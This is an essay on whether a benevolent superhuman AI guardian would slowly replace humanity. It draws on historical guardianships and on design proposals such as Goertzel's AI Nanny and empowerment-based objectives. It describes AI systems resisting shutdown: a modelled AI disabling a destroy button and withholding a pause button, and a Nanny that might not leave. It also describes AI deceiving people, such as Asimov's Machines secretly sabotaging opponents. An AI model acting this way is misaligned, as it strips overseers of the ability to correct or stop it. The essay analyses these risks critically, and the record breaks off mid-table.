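Some people would not want to resist replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. On this view, people pass on mostly knowledge and aspirations, and they can do so without genes, as teachers do with pupils and parents do with adopted children. Humans could be proud of machines that took human learning to other stars, and could then retire, as parents do when their children have outdone them. If humanity ended this way, it would be no sadder than the passing of any other generation.

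The comparison to parents and children explains why having such heirs would be good, but not why humanity would have to leave. Parents die because their bodies wear out, but a species has no fixed lifespan, and a guardian could spare the Earth while giving up little. Someone who shared Moravec's view could reply that nobody would have to push humanity out. On this view, if people chose to have fewer children because they were content with what they had made, they would lose nothing they wanted to keep.

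The heirs would also have to be conscious, or no one would enjoy the inheritance. Chalmers's argument is less reassuring here than it is about uploads, because it begins with a conscious brain and replaces each part with an exact equivalent. It doesn't apply to a machine mind that engineers designed from scratch. People would probably ask the guardian whether machines could feel anything, but if the guardian were such a machine, it would be giving evidence about its own kind.

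### Four tests on one island

To tell growth from replacement, people could ask whether memory and culture continued, whether everyone gave informed consent at each step, whether they could have turned back, or whether earlier generations would have approved. These tests can give different results for the same case.

Suppose again that there is an island of a thousand people whose council keeps its powers. Each of twenty generations, over about 600 years, adopts one alteration. The first improves recall. Later ones slow ageing, replace neurons with silicon and, finally, let the islanders share thoughts. Each islander decides at twenty-five, after the guardian has honestly described the change and promised to reverse it on request. Each generation still cares about 90 per cent of what its parents cared about.

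By the end, a thousand minds know every song the founders wrote, but they never sing. They no longer form couples or families, because everyone knows everyone else's mind directly. The council still governs, so the islanders have not lost their role, but they may have changed into something else. Suppose the guardian had described these people to the founders, and most of the founders had been horrified.

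| Test | Between one generation and the next | Between the founders and the last islanders |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and culture continue | Yes, with 90% of concerns shared | Memory does, but only about 12% of concerns remain |
| Everyone gave informed consent | Yes | Nobody chose the whole path |
| People could turn back | Yes | Yes, but at the cost of most of what they know |
| Earlier generations would approve | Yes | No |

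Each step in the islanders' change counts as growth under every test, and the tests disagree only when applied to the whole change. Dave's 100 operations are similar, since each month looks harmless. But the islanders' small changes add up, while Dave ends with the mind he started with because his silicon does exactly what his neurons did.

The consent is also less informed than it looks. Chalmers mentions a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, an islander who is about to share her thoughts for the first time doesn't know what that will be like, however honestly and completely the guardian describes it.

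In one sense, the whole island could turn back. The guardian could raise children from the founders' stored DNA and teach them the songs. Parfit would presumably treat these children like the restarted club, and say it doesn't matter whether they are the same people revived or a new people who resemble them. On Weber's account they look more like replicas. He notes that if one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and somebody put the original matter back in place, the result would be a replica. A few families who had never changed would make a great difference, because the children could then learn the songs from people who still sang them.

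Approval by earlier generations is too strict a test to use alone. Many Europeans of 1700 would have been horrified by the decline of the churches and the freedom of women today. Not everyone consented to industrialisation, and nobody can now undo it. The last three centuries therefore fail three of the four tests, yet few people would say that something else has replaced humanity, probably because so much has continued. People still fall in love, bring up children and fear death, and they can read a novel from 1719 and recognise the characters.

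By that standard, the island looks more like replacement than growth. Nobody deceived or forced the islanders, and each of them may have been better off for the change, so Bostrom could still call the outcome good. But their consent shows only that nobody wronged them, not that anything the founders cared about is left. The islanders could have corrected the drift by using their right to turn back, but nobody used it in 600 years.

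## What happened in earlier cases of guardianship?

Nobody has lived under a superhuman guardian, but people have often held final control over others and claimed to use it for the benefit of those they controlled. The United States has treated Native American nations as its wards for nearly two centuries. After the Second World War, the United Nations placed eleven territories under foreign trustees, who were supposed to prepare them for self-government. People have also kept domestic animals for thousands of years.

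### A nation as a ward

By the 1820s, the Cherokees of the south-eastern United States had a written constitution, a code of laws, courts and schools. The federal government had encouraged them by treaty to take up farming, and many had done so. But Georgia wanted their land. In 1828 and 1829 it passed laws that annulled Cherokee law, divided Cherokee territory among Georgia's counties and stopped Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. According to the Cherokees' complaint, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, they asked the president for the protection their treaties promised, and he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia.

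In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that most of the judges considered the Cherokees a distinct political society, able to govern itself. But he also wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian", and he called them a "domestic dependent" nation. Only a foreign nation could bring this kind of case, so the Court refused to hear it. A few years later, the army forced most of the Cherokees to move west, and thousands died.

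Mill thought that a people who had learned to govern themselves would sooner or later get their way. The Cherokees had learned to do so, as the US Supreme Court acknowledged, but this did not protect them from Georgia, a stronger neighbour, when their guardian, the United States, chose not to step in.

### Allotment and the friends of the Indian

Many Native American tribes owned their land in common. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into plots and offered the remaining land for sale. According to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*, the Act aimed to dissolve tribal lands and leadership and assimilate Native families. Supporters believed that owning private property would "civilise" Native people.

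Origins' *Dawes Act* shows how little the evidence affected this belief. Dawes had met leaders of the Cherokees and four other nations in Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma. The Cherokee chief reported that every family in his nation had a home and that it had built its own schools and hospitals. Dawes complained that the people there had no selfishness, "which is the bottom of civilization." He saw their success as a failure because he judged his wards' welfare by a standard they didn't share.

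Native nations held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, so they lost about 65 per cent of their land. *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the 1934 figure at 52 million, which would make the loss about 62 per cent.

OUPblog attributes the policy to both greed and humanitarianism, and there is evidence of each. Reformers in the eastern states, who had no use for the land, did much to design the act. But in 1880, a minority of the House committee considering an earlier allotment bill said the bill's real purpose was to take land that treaties had given to the tribes. Teaching American History's *Americanizing the Indian* adds that party had little effect on how representatives voted on that bill, but that those who lived nearer to Indian land were more likely to support it. Some of them may have sincerely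 believed that allotment would reduce conflict with settlers. Still, if concern for the tribes had been the main motive, it is hard to see why support would have been strongest among representatives whose voters wanted the land.

The reformers' sincerity did not make the policy less harmful. FEMA notes that the policy's sponsors failed to anticipate much of what followed. Tribal society weakened, people from nomadic nations struggled to become farmers, and swindlers took land from many of the new owners.

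Some of this happened because part of the guardianship had an end date. The government held each plot in trust for its owner, usually for 25 years, and the owner couldn't sell it during that time. When the trust expired, the government stopped protecting the land but kept its control over the people. The owner received full title and could sell the land, be cheated out of it or lose it for unpaid taxes.

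### Who could check the guardian?

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, went to court to stop an allotment of tribal land. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches said no sale of their common land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892, government negotiators got an agreement that opened about two million acres to settlers. Lone Wolf's side said too few men had signed it, that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre when it was $1, and that Congress had then changed the text without asking them.

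In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tribes without deciding whether any of this was true. It held that Congress could override a treaty with its wards, and that courts "must presume that Congress acted in perfect good faith" and could not inquire into its motives. Anyone Congress had harmed would have to seek relief from Congress. The Court described the loss of the land as only a change in how the government invested the tribes' property. Plains Humanities reports that the decision set off a rush of further allotments.

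The opinion also quotes an earlier judgment on the source of the government's power. The earlier judges wrote that the tribes were weak and helpless largely because of how the government had dealt with them, and that from this weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power." On this reasoning, a guardian that weakens its wards gains authority over them, even if it had no interest in making them dependent.

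### The boarding schools

The government also tried to assimilate its wards. From 1819 to 1969 it ran or supported boarding schools for Native children, 417 of which were identified in a federal investigation. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2022) describes staff giving children English names, cutting their hair, making them do military drills and punishing them for speaking their own languages. The children did a great deal of manual work, partly because the schools were short of money, and often learned trades that were of little use in an industrial economy. The government paid for the schools partly with money it held in trust for the tribes.

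At least 973 children died at federal Indian boarding schools, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024). The investigators acknowledged that the true number is higher, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools* (2024).

The government's aims also seem to have drifted. Newland concludes that the government started the schools as part of an effort to acquire land, because people cut off from their culture would be easier to separate from their territory. Over time, assimilation became an objective in its own right, so the policy could continue even where little land was left to gain.

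### Handing control back

Congress stopped allotment in 1934, but federal officials kept running most services on reservations. In the 1950s Congress tried to end the guardianship by withdrawing federal recognition and protection from more than a hundred tribes. Many lost land and services as a result, and Congress later restored recognition to many of the tribes.

The Self-Determination Act of 1975 let tribes take over federal programmes and keep the federal money that paid for them. In the act's findings (*25 USC 450*), Congress said that long federal domination had served to "retard rather than enhance" the progress of Native people by denying them the chance to develop leadership skills. Congress, itself the guardian, was making an argument close to Mill's against the good despot. By 2015 tribes were running more than half of all federal Indian programmes, according to Strommer and Osborne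 (2015).

The tribes have regained only part of their role. With Congress's permission, they again run many of their own schools, clinics and courts, but they have not recovered most of the land, and Congress can still override them.

Still, it is encouraging that Native nations survived to regain it. For more than a century, a far stronger government tried, sometimes by force, to absorb them into the general population. When the U.S. Department of the Interior released his final report, Newland said these policies had undeniably failed.

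### Trustees who had to leave

The stated purpose of the United Nations trusteeship system was much better. The UN Charter of 1945 required trustees to promote the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence", taking account of their freely expressed wishes. Most of the territories had been German colonies until the First World War, and their trustees were the countries that had governed them since then.

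The Charter also gave outsiders ways to check the trustees. Each trustee had to send the UN an annual report based on a detailed questionnaire. Inhabitants could send petitions directly to the Trusteeship Council, where countries that ran trust territories had only half the seats. The Council also sent missions to the territories. After a mission visited Tanganyika in 1954, most of its members suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

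All eleven guardianships ended.

| Territory | Trustee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| French Togoland | France | Independent as Togo, 1960 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent as Cameroon, 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independent as part of Somalia, 1960 |
| British Cameroons | Britain | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon, 1961 |
| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961; now part of Tanzania |
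| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, with Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Independent as part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Three states linked to the US by treaty and one US commonwealth; Palau came last, in 1994 |

The trusteeship system has a perfect record on paper, but it may deserve only part of the credit. Britain ruled Uganda and Kenya without trusteeship, and both became independent within about two years of Tanganyika, the trust territory next to them. Empires were breaking up everywhere, and most trust territories would probably have become independent around the same time anyway. The clearest contrast is South West Africa, which, like Tanganyika, was a former German colony. South Africa refused to place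 it under trusteeship and held on to it until 1990, when it became independent as Namibia. But a government that intends to leave is more likely to accept inspectors, so this contrast doesn't prove that inspections brought independence sooner.

Supervision also did little when a trustee had strong interests of its own. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, nearly all after the islands became part of its trust territory. Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but the tests went on for another four years. On Nauru, the trustees mined phosphate for fertiliser and had stripped about a third of the island by the time it became independent. Nauru later sued Australia, which settled the case in 1993.

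Somaliland was the only UN trust territory with a fixed end date from the start. Italy had ten years from 1950 and left on time, but the democracy that followed fell to a military coup in 1969. The deadline ensured that Italy would leave, but not that Somaliland would be ready. Elsewhere, trustees could always say that their wards weren't ready yet, so the visiting missions mattered because they gave the UN an opinion from someone other than the trustee.

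### What keepers do to animals

In all these cases, wards and guardians were equally intelligent, and the wards mainly lacked money, schooling and power. Domestic animals are a closer parallel to people under a superhuman guardian in one respect, since they will never catch up with their keepers.

Keepers can change a population a great deal without meaning to, just by breeding from the animals they like best. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He gave the example of two flocks of Leicester sheep, which their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either man of bringing in other sheep, yet the flocks had grown so different that they looked like separate varieties.

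An experiment on foxes shows how fast domestication can happen when selection is strong. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. His team regularly tested each pup by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They let only the tamest breed, usually no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, described the results in *American Scientist* in 1999. The tamest foxes, which she called the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. They made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote.

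Some of the foxes also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears, although nobody had selected for these. Many biologists took this as evidence that breeding for tameness also produces a set of physical changes. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that interpretation in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. They also found photographs of tame and spotted foxes from decades before Belyaev started. Trut and two colleagues disputed this account. The criticism weakens the claim about physical changes much more than the claim about behaviour, which changed under selection in Siberia whatever the foxes were like when they arrived.

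If Lord and colleagues are right, the Canadian farms are a better example of drift than Belyaev's experiment. Belyaev set out to make foxes tame, whereas the farmers wanted good pelts and animals they could handle, and partly domesticated the foxes as a side effect.

Affection doesn't prevent harm of this kind. Bulldog owners are usually very fond of their dogs, but breeders have given the dogs the large heads and narrow hips that people like. A British survey published in 2010 found that vets delivered more than 80 per cent of bulldog litters by Caesarean. Without people, the breed would probably disappear within a generation or two. Cattle have done better, at least in numbers, with about 1.5 billion alive today, but the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627.

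A guardian would not have to choose who had children for something similar to happen to people. Suppose it gave family homes a little sooner to couples who caused it little trouble, and they had slightly more children as a result. Breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The selection differential is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, differs from the average person. If heritability is 0.3 and parents are 0.02 standard deviations more compliant than average, compliance rises by 0.006 standard deviations per generation. Nobody would notice this in a lifetime. But the average person would be more compliant than 73 per cent of the original population after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years,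 and more compliant than nearly all of it after 500. These numbers are invented, and they assume that nothing pushes the other way, but the selection is tiny compared with the selection applied to the foxes.

### Which lessons survive the differences?

Much of what happened to these wards is little evidence of how a wise and well-meaning guardian would behave. Such a guardian wouldn't have taken the tribes' land, tested bombs on the Marshall Islands or run schools in which hundreds of children died, and it would have foreseen that swindlers would buy up the allotments. The loss of 90 million acres after 1887 reflects greed and carelessness, and Dawes's contempt for people who shared their land reflects prejudice. A guardian without these faults could still drift into replacement.

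The reasoning in *Lone Wolf* is a problem even with a better guardian. Courts that presume the guardian's good faith would be right while it stayed kind, perhaps for centuries, and each correct ruling would make the presumption look wiser. But they would have no way to find out if its values slowly changed. A superhuman guardian would make this worse, because people would have more reason to defer to it and be less able to judge its motives.

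A guardian doesn't need bad motives to gain power from its wards' weakness, either. If people can't run hospitals because the guardian has always run them, the guardian has a sound reason to keep running them, and that reason gets stronger every year. We can't tell from the American case how large this effect is, because the government also weakened the tribes in many other ways. But the case suggests that a guardian can recognise the harm and hand work back, and that wards can resume that work after several generations.

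The trusteeship record is harder to apply. The trustees answered to countries as powerful as themselves, and staying was becoming expensive for them. A single guardian with final control over the whole Earth would have no equals to answer to, and keeping its wards would take almost none of its resources. The territories' independence is therefore weak evidence that such a guardian would leave. It is better evidence that wards can manage alone before their guardian thinks they can, since Tanganyika's trustee thought that even independence in 20 years was too soon to promise.

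The animal cases are a better comparison on the two points where the human cases are worst, because keepers are far more capable than their animals and have had thousands of years to change them. But keepers bred animals mostly for food, work or looks, and the animals, unlike people, could neither object nor choose their mates. A guardian could also measure its effect on people far more carefully than Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess measured theirs. That would help only if the guardian thought to look and counted a calmer, more cooperative population as a loss.

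Native nations knew that someone was trying to change them, an advantage that well-treated wards might lack. Parents hid children from the school agents, and people kept holding ceremonies that officials had banned. Williams had this kind of resistance in mind when he compared his aliens' reform of humanity to a strong group absorbing a weaker one. A kind guardian would give people nothing to hide from, so the survival of Native nations under a hostile policy doesn't show that a people would last as long under a gentle one.

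## Which designs for guardianship would resist the drift?

If wards under a gentle guardian might see nothing to resist, any safeguard against the drift would have to be built in from the start. People who expected to hand over control could build a guardian that only sets general rules, or one that must leave by a fixed date. They could also give it the goal of keeping people powerful, or have it protect communities that live without its help.

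### Rules instead of rescues

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) begins by explaining why judges follow old precedents even when they know more than the judges who set them. Following precedent makes the law predictable, so people can plan their own lives around it.

He thinks a guardian's help can harm people in two ways. They may trust it so much that they stop making an effort, as Mill feared. Or the help may cut the link between what they choose and what happens to them. To illustrate the second danger, he imagines an AI that makes sure you have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned nearly all of the million yourself, but if it had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole amount. The AI could instead have given you a million dollars regardless of what you were going to earn.

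| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up | Total if the AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, your work makes no difference to what you end up with. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. Yudkowsky admits it is odd to care how a helper decided what to give. If he wanted to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind who cured it or how. But he thinks people may reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

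He proposes a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People pray to gods but not to gravity, because they know gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it.

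A guardian of this kind might prevent every death from infection but leave people to set their own broken legs and run their own courts. People would keep many of their skills because they would still need them, and their work would still make a difference. A change in the guardian would also be easier to notice. If it had promised never to interfere in elections and then did, people could tell that something had gone wrong, whereas a guardian that decides each case separately can always offer a reason for interfering.

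Yudkowsky has also argued that the guardian should not be a person, partly because it would be wrong to undo the creation of a person. This would also make it easier for the guardian to exit, because a mechanism without feelings could shut down without anyone being wronged, while a person would have a claim to go on living after finishing its work.

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Four supercomputers called Machines manage the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds that they have been making small errors that harmed people and companies linked to a movement against the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they remove their opponents from positions of influence, and they hide this because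 people would resent it.

Calvin defends the Machines by saying that humanity never controlled its future, since economic and environmental forces always did. But those forces don't target the people trying to understand and control them. A merchant ruined by a drought can dig a well, and later droughts won't adapt to it. The Machines respond to each opponent individually, so nobody can learn to work around them, and they remove the people most likely to notice if they began to make real mistakes.

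A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that fixed rules could be both good enough to improve the world and simple enough for people to understand. If people couldn't understand the rules, they would in effect be living under an alien mind, and might find a guardian that seemed like a person easier to predict. Someone replied that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because they think in similar ways. That similarity would help only if the guardian kept to rules that people could have written. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems already fail his test, because no single person can know all the regulations.

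A harder problem arises when a rule has a terrible result. Suppose a boy falls through the ice on a lake, and the guardian's rules cover infections but not ice. The guardian could easily save him, but then other parents would worry less about the ice. It could instead make a general rule that ice never breaks under a child, which would at least be predictable. But somebody will ask for a new rule after every accident, and most of the requests will be reasonable. After ten thousand new rules, the world might be as safe, and as empty of things to do, as the one in *With Folded Hands*. To prevent this, the guardian would have to limit how often it changes the rules, and some children it could have saved would drown. A very strict limit would also lock in any mistakes in the original rules.

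### A guardian with an end date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would look after humanity for a limited time. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have worldwide surveillance and an enormous number of robots. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI rapidly becomes vastly more intelligent than people, until humans had worked out how to make it go well.

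Goertzel's reasoning is that nobody can halt technology, that it will let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that governments are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it improves itself. He would give it these goals, among others:

- to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job;
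- to avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals;
- to avoid changing its goals, or raising its intelligence quickly;
- to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The time limit is the most interesting part, because every kind of drift takes time. Two hundred years is about seven generations. If people hand over 2 per cent of their remaining decisions in each generation, they still make about 87 per cent of them at the end. If 1 per cent of unaltered people change in each generation, 93 per cent remain unaltered. And if the guardian replaces itself every ten years, with a 0.999 chance of keeping its values each time, the chance that those values survive all 20 successions is 98 per cent. A deadline would limit all these losses even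 if nobody understood their causes.

But the Nanny would have to leave on time. A guardian that sincerely wanted to step down in 2250 would have the same reason to protect that goal as other agents have to protect theirs, but its other goals could conflict with it. After seven generations, most people alive would never have known life without the Nanny, and a strong majority might beg it to stay. It would then have a strong inhibition against carrying out its mandate to leave. It would also have to let researchers learn how to build its more intelligent successor while stopping anyone from building one early.

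Goertzel doesn't intend the deadline to be absolute. If people still didn't know how to create a safe superintelligence after the 200 years, he would consider launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Trustees who said that their wards weren't ready often wanted more time too. If the Nanny's care made people more passive, they would be less ready after each term, and the case for another would grow stronger. The abstract of Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even allows for a Nanny that delays the Singularity forever.

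The Nanny would also hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, so humanity would probably exchange one guardian for another that it understood even less. Goertzel compares the Nanny to a human nanny who leaves once the children have grown up, but the comparison doesn't fit well because people would probably still have a guardian after the Nanny left.

*Nanny AI*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, lists three options for when the guardianship ends: after a set time, when certain conditions are met, or never. A set date is hard to dispute but doesn't depend on whether people are ready. A condition such as "when people can govern themselves safely" takes readiness into account, but someone has to judge whether it has been met, and that would probably be the guardian. Rehearsals might help. For example, the guardian could withdraw from the courts for one year in every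 ten. Some defendants would get worse trials in those years, but people would get practice, see what went wrong, and come to treat the guardian's withdrawal as normal.

LessWrong also describes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel's first step isn't much easier than building the superintelligence itself. Even if the Nanny began with goodwill, its designers would still have to specify exactly what counts as handing over control, and an error might not show until the deadline came. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody discovers a fatal flaw just after launch.

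### A guardian whose goal is human power

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI should treat preserving people's agency as a goal in its own right, separate from satisfying them. To do this, a guardian would need some way to measure agency. Researchers often use *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the later states of the world:

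empowerment = max I(action; later state)

Mutual information, I, is how much knowing the action reduces your uncertainty about the result, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A woman facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. With two doors she has 1 bit, which falls to about 0.53 bits if each door takes her to the wrong room a tenth of the time. If all the doors lead to the same room, she has none, because her choice makes no difference.

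An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what that person wants. Du and colleagues tested this in *AvE* (2020) with a simulated person trapped by blocks in the corner or centre of a grid. The assistant didn't know where the person was trying to go, but it could give them more places to reach by moving a block. The assistant freed the person in 99 to 100 per cent of trials.

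The results are less encouraging when a second person is present. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one user's empowerment on small grids that also contained a bystander. They generated 400 layouts in groups of 100 and varied the assistant's abilities between groups. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on its abilities. In one layout, it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so wouldn't help the user.

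Assistants that tried to work out the user's goal and help achieve it did no better. When they could also freeze the bystander, they reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts. Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the two people's combined empowerment, testing it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These were simulated people on grids of 25 squares, so the percentages are weak evidence about real life. A guardian of all humanity would have no bystanders in this sense, but it would still have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

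In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an answer by starting from properties that a good measure of human power should have and working out which formulas satisfy them. The measure shouldn't depend on knowing what people currently want. Two reliable options should count for more than two gambles. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise the total, and someone who is already all-powerful should add nothing to it.

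They build the measure in stages. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates C, the chance that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. This estimate allows for people's mistakes and for what they believe others will do. The AI then combines the goals into one person's power, I, and combines everyone's power into a total, P:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

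P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits, as with the doors. Someone with only a 50 per cent chance at each of the four has 0 bits, the same as a person with one certain outcome. (The square in the first formula is the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, and other powers above 1 are possible.)

The number ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit give only 0.68. A high ξ protects a person's last real choice. If k other people also have 1 bit each, and k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 never raises the total, however much power the others gain. With ξ at 33, this would protect one person against the combined gains of eight billion others.

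Finally, the AI adds up the totals over time, giving later ones less weight and preferring steady power to a mix of good and bad periods. It then favours actions that raise the result, but does not always choose the one that raises it most, because the measure is bound to leave out something important.

Heitzig and Potham use small mathematical models to predict how such an AI would behave. It would offer people a manageable number of options instead of as many as possible. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also ask people to confirm their orders. If they give the wrong order a tenth of the time and are fairly patient, it would ask once before acting, so a mistake would get through only if someone made it twice. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested these predictions on a large scale or with real people.

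Their model of an off switch is less reassuring. The AI can let people have a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It would usually disable the second, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It would allow the first only under certain conditions. A pause button gives people one extra bit of power, the choice of whether to press it, but while the AI is paused they lose whatever its help was adding. As a rough rule, the AI allows the button if

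chance of a pause × bits lost during a pause < 1

In one simulation, the guardian's help added 10 bits, and the guardian allowed people a pause button only if the chance that they would press it at each opportunity was below about one in eleven. If its help added 50 bits, the rough rule would put the limit at one in 50. The more people depended on the guardian, the less willing it would be to let them pause it, so it would take the button away for their own good when their dependence was most worrying.

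The measure also counts what people can get by asking as part of their power, so a ward whose guardian grants every wish has enormous power even if she can't do anything herself and sees no point in trying. To reduce this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down at any time. If it assumed a 1 per cent chance of failure every year, it would calculate a 63 per cent chance that people would have to manage without it within a century, so it would have a strong reason to keep them able to. They also suggest making it assume that it might become corrupt and start trying to reduce human power. This could help protect against changes in the guardian's values, since a guardian that made this assumption would have a reason to keep people able to stop it, and might therefore leave the destroy button alone.

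Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them cooperate, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. It would also need to know who counts as human. An enhanced person can achieve more goals than an unaltered one, so a guardian that gives priority to the weakest might press enhancement hardest on the people who had so far declined it. Some people might have the goal of remaining unaltered, but that would be only one of the many goals the AI adds up.

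### Protected communities and a right to leave

A guardian could also let people choose how much of its help they want. It could set aside large territories where communities make their own rules about that help. People in one valley might accept its medicine but teach their own children and run their own courts. Another valley might allow nothing invented after 1950. The guardian would keep outsiders from taking the land, and anyone could move out. Goertzel wants something like this after his Nanny's term ends, when "legacy humans" could stay as they are while others, including copies of himself, merged with AI.

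People in these communities would still have the old skills and reasons to use them. If the rest of humanity changed its mind after a thousand years, it would have living teachers. The communities would also show everyone else what life was like with less help, giving them something to compare their own lives with.

The reserve need not be large, and it could survive steady losses. Suppose the communities hold 1 per cent of humanity, have just enough children to replace those who die, and lose 15 per cent of their members each generation. They would stay the same size if about one outsider in 660 joined them each generation. The Amish manage with almost no converts, but only because they have large families.

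A right to leave protects people from their own community as well as from the guardian, but permission to leave is not enough. A sixteen-year-old girl in the 1950 valley who wants to study modern medicine, for example, has to know that the outside world exists and roughly what it is like. She also needs money, somewhere to live, and a way to come home if she regrets leaving. If the guardian doesn't tell the valley what to teach its children, she may never find out that she has a choice, but if it does, some parents will see that as the interference they moved there to avoid.

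The guardian would also have to interpret people's movements carefully. If half the valley leaves, that may mean its way of life has failed, or only that the outside world is very tempting. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that choices alone are a poor guide to what people value, because choices also reflect addiction, fashion and social pressure. For example, someone may put a career before friendships out of ambition or because of pressure, and the choice looks the same. Edelman and colleagues want AI and institutions to work with descriptions of values that record why people care about something, and to avoid imposing a single picture of a good life. They acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

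Leaving can also weaken the places people leave. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when dissatisfied people can easily go elsewhere, those who care most about quality may go first, leaving nobody to complain. If a hundred people in a town of a thousand care strongly about governing themselves, and eighty of them move to the valley, the remaining twenty will lose every vote on it. The valley would govern itself, but the rest of humanity might become passive even faster.

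The most serious limit is that nobody could entirely leave the guardian. A community beyond its reach could endanger everyone else by engineering a virus or building a rival superintelligence, so the guardian would have to inspect even communities that wanted nothing to do with it. It would also decide what counted as dangerous, and if its values had drifted, it might widen that definition over time. The communities would exist by its permission, much as reservations existed by permission of Congress.

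### Can a guardian give up control?

The table compares how well each design would resist the four routes of drift, assuming that it worked as intended.

| Design | Loss of skill and self-rule | Loss of purpose | Change in the guardians | Change in the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rules | Good, since people must manage most things themselves | Good, since their efforts matter | Some, since a broken rule is easy to notice | Little, unless the rules cover it |
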